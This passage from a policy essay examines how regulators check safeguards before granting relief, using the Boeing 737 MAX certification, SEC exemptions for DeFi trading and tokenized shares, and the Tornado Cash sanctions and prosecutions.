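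The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within two years of the model entering service, killing 346 people. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after collecting about 600,000 pages of records.

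The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when the aircraft met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. Two sensors on the fuselage measured that angle, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

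On 29 October 2018 this happened more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta before it crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise and correct such a fault, although most did not know that MCAS existed. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test, and the rules did not require it to.

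The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf because it has too few engineers to do it all. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that these included the flight controls. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports that the FAA office supervising Boeing had 47 staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the agency. In an internal survey that year, 39% of the Boeing delegates who answered said they had experienced undue pressure. One delegate warned colleagues in 2016 about repeated activation and faulty sensor data but did not tell the FAA.

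Boeing also influenced how closely the FAA looked. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found minutes from 2013 in which employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing never classified MCAS as safety-critical. In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail surface at low speed, and within hours asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The FAA let Boeing's safety classification stand, whereas the NRC had refused to go further with Oklo until it understood how the company had made its own.

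The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The process allowed the FAA to approve a safeguard based on assumptions it had not examined.

The FAA's (2022) summary of its review of the aircraft lists the single sensor as the first safety issue. World of Aviation reports that MCAS now reads both sensors. Congress changed the system of delegation through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and must check assumptions about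 how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features. It can impose larger penalties on a company that puts undue pressure on these employees.

The law kept delegation, and some of the problems continued. Senate Commerce Committee investigators later reported that the FAA was still looking into undue pressure at Boeing. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remain open. One is to update the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft models, and MCAS came into service as such an addition.

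### What an accepted claim needs

The first two features of NuScale's case were a defined accident and a measurable limit. An engineer can test whether a person one mile away would receive less than 1 rem after a particular accident, but nobody can test the broad claim that passive cooling makes a plant safe. The limit came from the reasoning behind the ten-mile zone, so the new design had to give the same level of protection as the rule NuScale wanted to relax.

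NuScale also disclosed its data to the regulator, including the final cut-off for earthquakes, which is the least that a claim of this kind requires. That cut-off is a trade secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole calculation. The reviewers were also independent. Neither the NRC's staff nor the advisory committee worked for NuScale, while Boeing's delegates depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion.

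Finally, the relief covered only what had been proven. The method applies to one company's design and affects the size of one zone, not the separate 50-mile zone for protecting food and water. The advisory committee warned that other types of reactor, which have little operating experience, would need a different justification.

These features suit software too, but the numbers behind them often do not. Unlike an earthquake, a thief looks for the weakest part of a system and can reuse a flaw that works, so an estimate that a program will fail once in 10 million years means little if someone is trying to break it. Many harms from software also lack a common unit like the rem. Stolen money is easy to count, but loss of privacy and harm from dangerous advice are not.

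Software is easier to test than a reactor. A developer can run a smart contract on millions of inputs or attack an AI model's safeguards before release, but nobody can melt a series of reactor cores as an experiment. Such tests would not necessarily have caught the fault in MCAS, which followed its instructions using a false reading. A smart contract that takes its prices from a single outside source has a similar weakness, which testing with correct prices will not reveal.

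A seven-year review is tolerable for a plant that will run for decades, but not for software that changes every few months. The NRC requires a finished plant to match the approved analysis before it loads fuel. Software would need a similar check at each significant update. Otherwise a developer would keep its regulatory relief even after changing the product that had justified it.

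## Checking that the safeguard covers the risks the rule was written for: crypto trading

Most rules address several risks, so a developer can prove that a safeguard works and still not deserve relief from the rule. For example, a trading app that never holds customers' money can still give them bad advice.

A regulator can check whether a safeguard covers a rule's risks by listing those risks and noting which design feature, if any, removes each one. The regulator then adds any risks that the design creates, such as faulty code. If the design deals with every risk behind a duty, the developer has a good case for relief from that duty. Otherwise, the regulator has to weigh the remaining risks against the burden of keeping the duty.

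### The risks behind broker and exchange rules

Most of the duties in the table below appear in Citadel Securities' *Tokenized U.S. Equity Securities & DeFi Trading Protocols*, a 2 December 2025 letter to the SEC that opposed broad exemptions for DeFi. Citadel Securities is a leading market maker, a firm that earns money by standing ready to buy and sell shares. Automated market makers could compete with it, so it had a motive to make the list long, but the duties listed are real.

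| Risk | Duty on brokers or exchanges | What the design can remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or loss of assets | Brokers keep customers' property separate and hold minimum capital | Customers' own wallets hold the assets, so the website's owner cannot take them | Assets that customers put into a pool, and the real shares that a token's issuer holds |
| Conflicts of interest | Brokers seek the best terms for each order and disclose how they route it | A fee that is the same for every venue gives the owner less reason to favor one | The owner still picks the venues and may own one of them |
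| Bad advice | Brokers who recommend a trade must act in the retail customer's best interest | A website that recommends nothing gives no advice | Rankings and default settings can still steer people |
| Manipulation | Exchanges watch for sham trades, and brokers may not trade ahead of customers | A fixed formula stops an operator from inventing a worse price for one customer | Outsiders can trade with themselves or get ahead of an order |
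| Outages and attacks | Exchanges and other large venues must meet technology standards | If one website fails, customers can reach the contract through another | Faulty code and attacks on the blockchain |
| Sudden price swings | Exchanges limit price moves and stop trading for major news | Nothing | All of the risk |
| Hidden prices | Exchanges report trades to a shared public feed | A public blockchain shows the trades made on it | Delays, trades made elsewhere, and no duty to look for a better price |
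| Money laundering | Brokers verify who their customers are | Investigators can trace payments between wallets | The blockchain does not name the wallets' owners |

The design does the most to address custody risk and does nothing about sudden price swings. It partly addresses the other risks, and how much depends on the product.

### How a pricing formula sets prices

An automated market maker shows why manipulation and price swings remain. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the American securities industry, explained to the SEC that users called liquidity providers supply the market maker's pool of assets. Under the constant-product formula, the quantities of the two assets in the pool, *x* and *y*, must multiply to the same number after each trade as before it.

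Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokenized shares and $100,000 in stablecoins. A very small purchase costs $100 a share, the ratio of the two quantities. A customer who buys 100 shares leaves 900 in the pool. To keep the product of the two quantities at 100 million, the pool must then hold 100,000,000 ÷ 900, or $111,111, in stablecoins. The customer therefore pays $11,111, an average of $111.11 a share. The same order would move the price much less in a larger pool.

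No employee chose that price, and anyone could have worked it out in advance, so the formula removes one danger that customers face with a human dealer. But a trader who sees the order coming can buy first. If the trader buys 50 shares for $5,263, the customer then pays $12,384 for 100. The trader sells the 50 shares back for $6,536 and keeps $1,273, which equals the customer's extra cost. The contract works as its developers intended throughout. Customers can limit this loss by setting a maximum price. A maximum of $11,500 for the whole order would limit it to $389.

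The formula also doesn't adjust for news. If the share jumps to $110 on the stock exchange, the pool keeps selling, starting at $100, until traders have bought enough to raise its price to match. In this example, they would gain about $238 at the liquidity providers' expense. An exchange can halt trading before a major announcement so that nobody has to trade at an outdated price, but a pool keeps trading unless someone has built in a way to stop it.

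### The safe-harbor proposal of August 2025

Developers have themselves endorsed matching safeguards to risks. On 13 August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which had committed more than $7.6 billion to crypto funds, co-signed a letter to the SEC with the DeFi Education Fund. The letter, *Recommendations Regarding a Safe Harbor for Applications from the Broker Registration Requirements*, starts from the principle that a trading app should be exempt from registration only if it does not create the risks that broker rules address.

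Under the proposal, an app would be presumed not to be a broker if it met four conditions. It must not hold customers' assets, exercise discretion over their trades, or solicit or recommend investments, and it must connect only to protocols that nobody controls. The SEC could rebut the presumption if customers turned out to face the risks of using a broker.

Discretion is the hardest condition to check, because many apps use software to find the cheapest route for a trade. Andreessen Horowitz and the DeFi Education Fund suggested that a developer could show such software is neutral in any one of three ways. The developer could let users and regulators read the code, run it in a way that produces cryptographic proof of what it did, or submit it to regular independent audits. Publishing the code is weak evidence on its own, because the company may be running a different version. The app's pay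 would also have to be the same whichever route the customer took.

They conceded that the apps do not run by themselves, even if the contracts might. A company usually operates each app, and it could plausibly solicit investors or recommend trades while taking a fee on each trade. The two organisations accepted that "some form of targeted regulation may be appropriate" for apps that create such conflicts of interest.

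They also wanted an exception for young protocols that someone still controls, provided the developers were pursuing decentralization in good faith and the protocol stayed below a size limit. They reasoned, sensibly, that a developer who gives up control too early may be unable to repair a flaw. But the exception allows the risk that the condition is meant to exclude. Good faith is hard to verify, so customers would depend mainly on the size limit for protection.

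Their legal support was *SEC v. Coinbase*, the only case in which a court had applied the broker definition to such an app. Coinbase, a crypto exchange, offered wallet software that compared prices on more than 100 trading venues and charged a 1% commission, but customers approved each trade and kept control of their assets. In March 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the SEC's claim that the wallet made Coinbase an unregistered broker, and held that charging a commission was not enough by itself to make it one. The ruling is good authority on what a broker is, but it did not decide whether customers of such an app face risks that need some other rule.

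### Citadel Securities' objections and the industry's reply

Citadel Securities supported tokenization but argued that DeFi trading often involves intermediaries under other names. Its list included app and wallet owners, liquidity providers, protocol developers and the validators who confirm transactions, along with the fees each may collect. It also argued that many protocols are legally exchanges because they bring buyers and sellers together under fixed rules, and that exempting them would create two sets of rules for the same share. In *Automated Market Makers, Tokenized Securities, and Technology Neutrality* (2026), by contrast, the crypto company Galaxy Digital argued that a defined class of automated market makers are not exchanges.

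The legal definition determines whether a venue needs an exemption, but not whether granting one would be safe. The debate over capital requirements came closer to the question of safety. Andreessen Horowitz and the DeFi Education Fund had said that an app that doesn't hold customer assets does not need the minimum capital the SEC requires of brokers. Citadel Securities pointed out that the SEC requires capital even from brokers that hold no customer assets, because a broker's failure can disrupt the market. The safe-harbor proposal had addressed only one of the rule's two purposes, protecting customer assets. Its supporters could still argue that a website's failure would cause little disruption if customers can reach the same contract through another site, but they would have to show that enough alternatives exist.

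Some of Citadel Securities' evidence was weaker. The firm reported that more than 40% of the digital-asset trading platforms that had failed since 2014 left users with nothing. That figure covers trading platforms in general, including ones that held their customers' assets, so it is of little use in judging a design that leaves assets in customers' wallets.

The industry answered on 12 December with the DeFi Education Fund's *Citadel Securities Letter re* (2025), which a16z and four others also signed. They showed that Citadel Securities had misused several quotations. For example, it had quoted the August proposal as saying that DeFi protocols can "intermediate transactions, restrict execution access, or derive priority-based advantages". In the proposal, an app qualifies only if nobody has these powers over the protocol. The correction is justified, but protocols that give someone such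 powers still exist. The signatories wrote that a protocol that is not credibly neutral is not DeFi at all. That definition protects DeFi's reputation but does not protect customers of the protocols it excludes.

The signatories also complained that Citadel Securities had presented law professor J.W. Verret's neutral description of front-running as an argument for it. They may be right about the tone, but they did not deny that front-running happens, and Verret describes it as a typical way for block producers to profit. The signatories had a stronger case on transparency. Citadel Securities had used a passage about trading away from the blockchain to suggest that DeFi trades are hard to see, although according to the source's next paragraph, public data are enough for monitoring decentralized protocols.

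The DeFi Education Fund and its co-signatories also accused the traditional financial industry of inconsistency. In 2024, SIFMA, whose members include Citadel Securities, had argued that companies running communication systems for traders are essentially software providers and that exchange rules do not suit them. But SIFMA was describing systems that cannot execute trades. Its argument might help the owner of a website that only prepares orders, but an automated market maker also executes them.

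Both sides wanted the SEC to make rules for tokenized shares through public notice and comment. SIFMA (2025) thought any exemption should go through the same process, and warned that a small, controlled trial has different risks from a heavily traded market. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee also recommended against a blanket exemption. The Blockchain Association, another industry group, objected that Citadel Securities had treated broad relief and no relief as the only options, when the SEC could grant targeted relief with conditions.

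### Relief for trading websites and software

The SEC staff's statement of 13 April 2026 gave targeted relief to the owners of trading websites and apps. It adopted most of the August proposal and was stricter in places. Andreessen Horowitz and the DeFi Education Fund had wanted apps to be allowed to highlight the best-priced route. Under the text that Markets Media reprinted, an app may let customers sort routes by price or speed but may not label one "best price" or "most reliable". If it shows only one route, customers must be able to see any others. An app may connect to a venue that its owner also runs, but it must disclose the link and use the venue on the same terms as unaffiliated apps do.

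These conditions and the rules on pay address conflicts of interest and bad advice. Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026) notes that the staff allowed a fee on each transaction, which the SEC has long treated as a hallmark of a broker, but prohibited payment for order flow, in which a venue pays for customers' orders. The relief excludes anyone who holds customers' funds, gives advice, arranges financing, or takes, routes or executes orders.

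The staff did not adopt the condition that apps connect only to protocols that nobody controls. Instead, the app's owner must have procedures to evaluate and audit venues on objective factors, such as security and neutrality. This avoids a difficult dispute about what counts as decentralized, but it lets a company that earns fees from the trades judge the venues.

The statement is weakest on attacks and front-running. An app's owner must disclose its policies, "if any", on cybersecurity and on protecting customers' trading information from manipulation, so an owner with no such policies can apparently still qualify by saying so. The software's parameters must be open to independent verification, but the staff did not appoint anyone to verify them. The staff also said that keeping records "may be helpful" but did not require it. The relief lapses on 13 April 2031 and covers only broker registration,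 so the law against securities fraud still applies. SIFMA's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration of CUIs Utilized to Prepare Transactions* (2026) raised concerns about both the substance of the staff's statement and the process behind it.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's promise to software providers, in staff letter 26-25, relies on similar features for derivatives. The letter's conditions cover custody, advice and some conflicts of interest, but not sudden price swings or manipulation by other traders, so they would not by themselves justify relief for a trading venue.

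### Relief for venues that trade tokenized shares

The SEC's order of 17 September 2026, issued two days after a Senate vote on the CLARITY Act failed, goes further because it exempts trading venues. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026) sets out the main conditions. The venue's smart contracts must be public, auditable and on a blockchain that anyone can use, and the venue must report trades and the state of its pools in machine-readable form shortly after each trade. These features counted as evidence because they let outsiders check the pool's pricing formula and whether the pool followed it.

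The SEC did not rely on the built-in safeguards alone. When the main exchange halts trading in a share, the venue must also stop trading the tokenized version, which reduces the risk of trading at outdated prices. The venue may not lend customers money to buy tokenized shares. It must keep records and show them to the SEC, and the laws against fraud and manipulation still apply. Each token must carry the same voting, dividend and liquidation rights as the ordinary share, so the exemption excludes tokens that only track a share's price.

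The order caps how many different shares a venue can offer and how much trading can take place in each. The first cap is 75 or 250 shares, depending on the tier, according to *Plan B Is Already Operational*, from the newsletter crypto research regulation lab (2026). Citadel Securities had argued in advance that such thresholds would not address its concerns. The caps limit how much money people can lose while the SEC watches, but they do not make a pool harder to manipulate. The drawback, which SIFMA identified, is that several quiet years in a small market would reveal little about a crash in a large one.

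The venues do not have to follow most of the SEC's rules on how exchanges compete for orders. One of these rules is meant to stop a venue from filling an order at a worse price than another venue displays. It would not apply to the customer in the earlier example, who paid an average of $111 a share when the price for a small purchase was $100. Morrison Foerster explains that such rules assume a list of competing bids and offers, which a pool does not have. This is a reason to write a different rule for pools, but the risk of paying too much remains. Disclosing fees and trades will help careful customers compare prices before they buy.

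The SEC also kept a check that many DeFi developers dislike. Anyone can inspect the contracts, but only users the venue has verified may trade. This helps prevent money laundering, but it creates a new risk, because venues can turn customers away unfairly. Exchanges must apply objective standards when they admit traders. The exemption instead requires each venue to tell users that the SEC will not review unfair denials of access, according to crypto research regulation lab. The order offers users no other protection against this risk.

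The exemption from dealer registration covers only firms that supply a pool with their own capital, so they are not risking money that customers entrusted to them in the pool. Companies that turn shares into tokens or hold the underlying shares get no relief. This fits the table, because a custodian could lose the real share even if the customer's wallet is secure.

Both exemptions expire on 17 September 2031. WilmerHale reports that Chairman Paul Atkins called the order a bridge to permanent rules, and that Commissioner Mark Uyeda compared it to earlier exemptions that allowed money market funds and exchange-traded funds to develop. The order took effect immediately and the SEC asked for comments afterwards, so venues got relief before the public process that both Citadel Securities and its critics had wanted.

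### The first venue

A venue can open without the SEC's approval, but it must publish a notice on its website at least 30 days before launch and tell the SEC within one business day. NuScale faced a much stricter requirement, since the nuclear regulator had to accept its method before anyone could use it. BTCS, a prospective liquidity provider, said on 28 September that it had filed the first notice under the dealer exemption. OKXICE, a joint venture between the crypto exchange OKX and Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, filed the first venue notice on 4 October.

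If an outside firm creates the tokens, the company whose shares they represent must receive advance notice and can object. OKXICE first selected the shares of 62 companies. By 2 November, 56 companies had objected, including Amazon, Netflix and Tesla, according to EconoTimes' *OKXICE Share-Token Objections Reach 56 in Nov. 2 Notice* (2026). OKXICE still opened later that month. Smith (2026), in *OKXICE launches 24/7 tokenized stock trading despite objections*, put the number of objectors at 67 by then, including Apple and Meta.

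EconoTimes' *SEC Order Limits OKXICE Objections to Specific Third-Party Stock Tokens* (2026) explains that a company's objection only keeps an outside firm's tokens of the company's shares off the venue, and the company can still create its own. Companies also have commercial reasons to object. Basar (2026) reported in *Issuers Have ‘Little Reason’ to Allow 3rd Party Stock Tokenization* that the firms that create the tokens get the revenue while the companies bear the risk. The number of objections is therefore poor evidence about whether the venue's safeguards work.

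Round-the-clock trading tests the built-in safeguards better. OKXICE's duty to halt trading depends on the main exchange, which is closed for most of the week. If bad news breaks on a Saturday, there may be no halt for OKXICE to follow, and the pool's price can fall as far as customers' selling and the pricing formula take it.

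## Checking who still controls the system: Tornado Cash and the liability of developers

In April 2026, the SEC's staff gave relief to trading websites without saying what it means to control a protocol. Judges in the United States and the Netherlands had to address that question in the cases over Tornado Cash, a service that hides where crypto payments come from.

Developers who say that "the code runs itself" usually mean that nobody is left for a regulator to license or supervise. The claim is wrong if someone can still change the code or decide who may use it, because a regulator can give that person duties. Profit is weaker evidence of control. Someone who earns money from every transaction has a reason to tolerate criminal customers and could pay for better safeguards, but may be unable to keep anyone out. Different people can control different parts of a product, so a regulator has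 to look at each part separately.

If it is true that nobody can alter a contract, no insider can rewrite it to rob its users, but nobody can repair it or stop criminals from using it either.

### How Tornado Cash works and who ran it

On most blockchains, anyone who knows the address of a person's wallet can see every payment it has made, which makes money laundering harder. A mixer is designed to defeat this tracing by hiding the link between the wallet that pays money in and the wallet that takes it out. The U.S. Treasury's *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets* (2026), a report to Congress, acknowledges that people use mixers lawfully, for instance to keep their wealth, business payments or charitable donations private. It also says North Korean hackers, who stole at least $2.8 billion in crypto between January 2024 and September 2025, are particularly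 adept at laundering money through mixers.

Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev launched Tornado Cash in 2019. Each of its pools accepts deposits of one fixed size, such as 1 or 10 units of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. When someone makes a deposit, the user's software creates a secret and stores a scrambled version of it in the pool's smart contract. To withdraw, the user gives the contract a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they know the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. The contract then pays a new wallet and marks the secret as used. If 100 people have deposited the same amount, an outsider with no other clues has a one in 100 chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit.

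| Part | What it did | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Pool contracts | Held deposits and paid withdrawals | Nobody, once the founders gave up the power to change them in 2020 |
| Website | Turned users' choices into commands for the contracts | The founders, according to prosecutors |
| Relayers | Sent withdrawals to the blockchain and paid the network fee | Separate operators, under rules set by token holders |
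| TORN token | Gave its holders votes on the rules | The holders, who included the founders |

A new wallet has no ether to pay the network's fee, and topping it up from the user's old wallet would expose the link between them. A relayer pays the fee and keeps part of the withdrawal. In 2022 the token holders adopted a system in which relayers had to lock up TORN to appear on the website's list. Relayers lost some of that TORN with each withdrawal they handled, and it went to holders who had locked up tokens of their own. Because relayers now had a reason to buy TORN, the founders had a financial interest in how much people used the mixer.

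Crowell & Moring's *Tornado Cash Charges Set Stage for Clash Over Control* reports that American prosecutors themselves stated in their indictment of Storm and Semenov that nobody could modify the pool contracts any longer. They alleged that the two men still controlled the website and paid to host it. The dispute was therefore more about whether "Tornado Cash" meant only the pools or the whole service than about whether the pools were immutable.

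In May 2023, an attacker took over Tornado Cash's voting system by hiding malicious code in a proposal. Once the token holders had approved it, the attacker gained more votes than all of them combined. The attacker could then control the tokens locked up for voting, but not the deposits in the immutable pools. The developers' claim held for the pools, but one person had been able to seize the supposedly decentralized organisation around them.

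### The sanctions and the Van Loon ruling

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American sanctions for the Treasury, put the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it. The listing barred Americans from any dealings with the service. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains that it covered the website's address and blockchain addresses associated with the mixer.

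Six users sued over the sanctions, which rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Act lets the government block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest, and the users argued that an immutable contract is nobody's property. They lost at first. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the district court found that the token holders' organisation had an interest in the contracts because they earned it revenue.

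On 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) summarises the main reason, which is that property must be something a person can own, and nobody can own these contracts because nobody can exclude others from using them. This was clear after the sanctions, when the pools kept working for anyone with an internet connection, including the North Koreans.

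OFAC's regulations define property more broadly, to include contracts and services. The judges held that an immutable smart contract is neither, as BakerHostetler's *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were Unlawful* (2024) explains. An ordinary contract needs an agreement between at least two parties, and a service needs someone to perform it. The judges also disagreed with the lower court about profit. They found that none of the immutable contracts entitled their creators to a benefit, as quoted in The Rage's *DOJ Doubles Down On Tornado Cash UI Charges*.

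*Van Loon* gives developers their best official support for the claim that software can run without an owner. But the judges were interpreting the word "property" in a 1977 statute. They did not find that the mixer was safe or that its founders had no duties. Dynamis LLP's *Decentralized Tech Triumph* quotes their suggestion that Congress might update the law. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* notes that prosecutors could still pursue the people involved. OFAC took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025.

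### The convictions of Pertsev and Storm

Dutch police arrested Pertsev in August 2022, and in May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of laundering $2.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* quotes the judge as calling the mixer "by its nature and design, a tool intended for criminals". Pertsev had argued that he could not control what the contracts did. The court answered that he and his co-founders had chosen that design, and that he should have built in a way to act against abuse if he had wanted one. He appealed, and left detention in February 2025 under electronic monitoring to prepare his case.

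The *Van Loon* judges considered only what the finished contracts were, whereas the Dutch court considered the decision to build them that way. The Dutch reasoning prevents a developer from escaping every duty by throwing away the keys. Taken much further, it would make publishing any privacy tool that criminals might find useful dangerous for developers.

Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) lists the three conspiracies with which American prosecutors charged Storm, which were to launder money, to violate sanctions and to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. The third charge originally included a failure to register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces money-laundering rules. Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* says that, before the indictment, the market generally believed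 that services which never hold customers' money did not have to register. Prosecutors dropped the registration allegation in May 2025, after the Justice Department told them to stop bringing cases over unwitting breaches of such rules. They kept the allegation that Storm's business moved money he knew came from crime.

At the trial in July 2025, prosecutors argued that the founders owned and controlled Tornado Cash, profited from selling TORN and knew that criminals were using the service. According to the news site cryptonewz (2025), they pointed out that the founders often changed the website and could have used those changes to make the mixer less attractive to criminals. Blockworks' *US government makes opening plea to jury in Roman Storm trial* reports that they also accused Storm of lying to theft victims when he told them he could do nothing to help. The defence replied that Storm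 was not to blame for what other people did with his code. Under cross-examination, a hacker agreed that he had never communicated or conspired with the founders.

In August the jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting charge and deadlocked on the other two. DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026) describes the mixed verdict as still shaping debates about developers' liability. The case that went to the jury did not depend on a missing licence, although the charge includes the word "unlicensed". Relief from registration would therefore not protect a developer against a charge like this one.

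Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla, who had also decided the Coinbase wallet case, to acquit him on every count. In November 2025 prosecutors answered that they had proved he built and controlled the service (cryptonewz, 2025). The motion is pending, and a retrial on the two undecided charges is set for April 2027.

### The screening on the website

The founders had added their own safeguard. In March 2022 hackers stole $625 million from the Ronin Bridge, which moves assets between blockchains, and OFAC attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group. The following month, Tornado Cash announced that its website was blocking wallets on the sanctions list. When someone connected a wallet, the website checked its address using an oracle from Chainalysis, a company that traces crypto payments.

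The safeguard had two large gaps. A thief could move stolen money from a listed wallet to a new one and connect that instead. The check also covered only the website, so anyone who could send commands directly to the contracts could avoid it. Blockworks' *Hacker, IRS agent take Storm trial stand as government winds down case* reports that prosecutors called Philip Werlau, an investigator at the analytics company AnChain.AI, to testify about the safeguard's limits. They wanted to show that the founders could have done more to guard against criminals.

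The indictment also alleged that Storm and Semenov made the change so they could announce that they were complying with sanctions, while agreeing in private messages that it would not work. If so, their conduct resembled Boeing's silence about its simulator test. Knowingly advertising an ineffective safeguard is worse than just building a weak one, because it may persuade outsiders to stop looking for a better one.

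The Rage, a publication sympathetic to privacy tools, says, more favourably, that the developers added the check to comply with sanctions law. The gaps can even support the defence. If criminals could reach the contracts without the website, stricter screening there might have inconvenienced them without stopping them, which is consistent with Storm's claim that he could do little for victims. But even if a determined criminal could get around the website, others might not have done so. Removing the easiest route into a pool can also reduce the number of ordinary users, whose deposits make the stolen ones hard to find.

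The best evidence would have been how many deposits the check blocked and how much stolen money passed through anyway. Chainalysis had some records, but The Rage reports that prosecutors tried to exclude them as hearsay. A custodian from the company was still due to testify about them. The jury deadlocked on the sanctions charge, to which the screening was most relevant, so it did not settle the matter.

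By adding the check, the founders showed that they could screen visitors to the website, which undermined any claim that the whole service was outside anyone's control. The check did not show that they could screen deposits made directly to the pools. Developers have an unfortunate incentive to leave out safeguards, because doing so leaves less evidence of control. A regulator can reduce this incentive by basing a developer's duties on what the developer is able to do, whether or not they have done it, and by crediting a safeguard only to the extent that it works.

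### Privacy Pools and the choice of an approved set

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and four co-authors proposed a stronger safeguard in *Blockchain Privacy and Regulatory Compliance* (2023). In their design, Privacy Pools, a user who withdraws money proves that it came from one of a chosen set of deposits, called an association set, without revealing which one.

Suppose Alice, Bob, Carl, David and Eve each deposit one coin, and Eve's is stolen. Once the theft becomes known, the other four can each prove that their withdrawal came from one of their four deposits. They lose a little privacy, since an observer now has a one in four chance of guessing which deposit was theirs, instead of one in five. Eve loses much more, because she can prove only that her money came from a set that includes her own deposit, which an exchange or a bank could refuse to accept.

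This fixes both gaps in the Tornado Cash screening. The proof concerns the deposit, so it applies whichever website the user visits. Moving stolen money to a new wallet beforehand would not evade the check either, provided that whoever compiles the set has traced the money to that wallet. The cryptography can prove that a deposit belongs to a set, but not that the set contains only legitimate money.

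Buterin and his co-authors expect specialists called association set providers to compile the sets. A provider might, for example, admit every deposit after seven days unless it had been found to be stolen by then. A theft discovered on the tenth day would be too late to keep the thief out. Stricter providers could admit only people whose identity they had checked. Under the proposal, users can choose a provider, and banks and exchanges can decide which providers to trust. If every bank trusted the same company, that company would in effect decide who may have financial privacy, and an honest user it rejected by mistake would need some way to appeal.

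The company 0xbow launched a version on Ethereum in March 2025 and compiles the approved set itself. A depositor it rejects can take the money back, but only publicly, to the wallet it came from. This sensibly limits the damage a mistake can do, but it also lets a thief take back stolen money, so the design hinders laundering without recovering anything for victims.

Privacy Pools is a good argument for relief from a ban on mixers or from a duty to collect every user's name, but not for removing outside oversight altogether. Exchanges have a reason to refuse Eve's money only if someone enforces the money-laundering rules against them. Someone independent also needs to check how well the provider identifies stolen deposits and how often it excludes honest ones.

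### Tests of control in guidance and legislation

Under FinCEN's 2019 guidance, someone who accepts customers' money and sends it on in a way that hides its source is a money transmitter and has to register, while someone who only supplies the software for doing this is not. For wallets that need more than one key, one test is whether the provider has "total independent control" over the customer's money. Tornado Cash doesn't fit neatly into either the transmitter or the software supplier category, because its founders supplied software and also ran a website that helped people use it.

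Storm relied on this guidance when he asked the court to dismiss the charges before trial. Judge Failla refused in September 2024, holding that a business can transmit money without controlling it. On that view, a developer can be a money transmitter even if he proves that only customers control their money.

The U.S. Treasury acknowledged in March 2026 that current rules do not fully account for protocols that are immutable or governed by large groups of users. It recommended that Congress specify which DeFi participants have duties, according to their roles and the risks involved. These could include services in which one person or a small group holds enough governance tokens to take control. A small share of the tokens can be enough when few holders vote. If a protocol has 100 million tokens but holders vote with only 10 million, someone who votes with 6 million wins every vote with 6%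 of the total.

The report also notes that some relayers and application operators already give wallets a risk score and reject transactions when the score exceeds a certain level. So screening is possible at points that operators control, even where nobody controls the contract. This weakens the argument that anti-money-laundering duties cannot be applied in DeFi, though the report does not measure how much crime the screening stops. The Treasury also wants FinCEN to consider whether to change or withdraw its 2019 guidance.

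Congress has considered a narrower test in the *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced as a separate bill. It would stop the government from treating a "non-controlling" developer as a money transmitter. A developer qualifies if it has neither the legal right nor the "unilateral and independent ability" to control or carry out transactions with users' assets. Tornado Cash's founders would probably have qualified, because only the depositor could withdraw money from a pool. Running the website, earning money from the token and being able to screen visitors would not have counted against them.

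The word "unilateral" could create a loophole. A company that needed one friendly partner's approval to move customers' money might argue that it could not do so unilaterally, even though the two together could take all of it.

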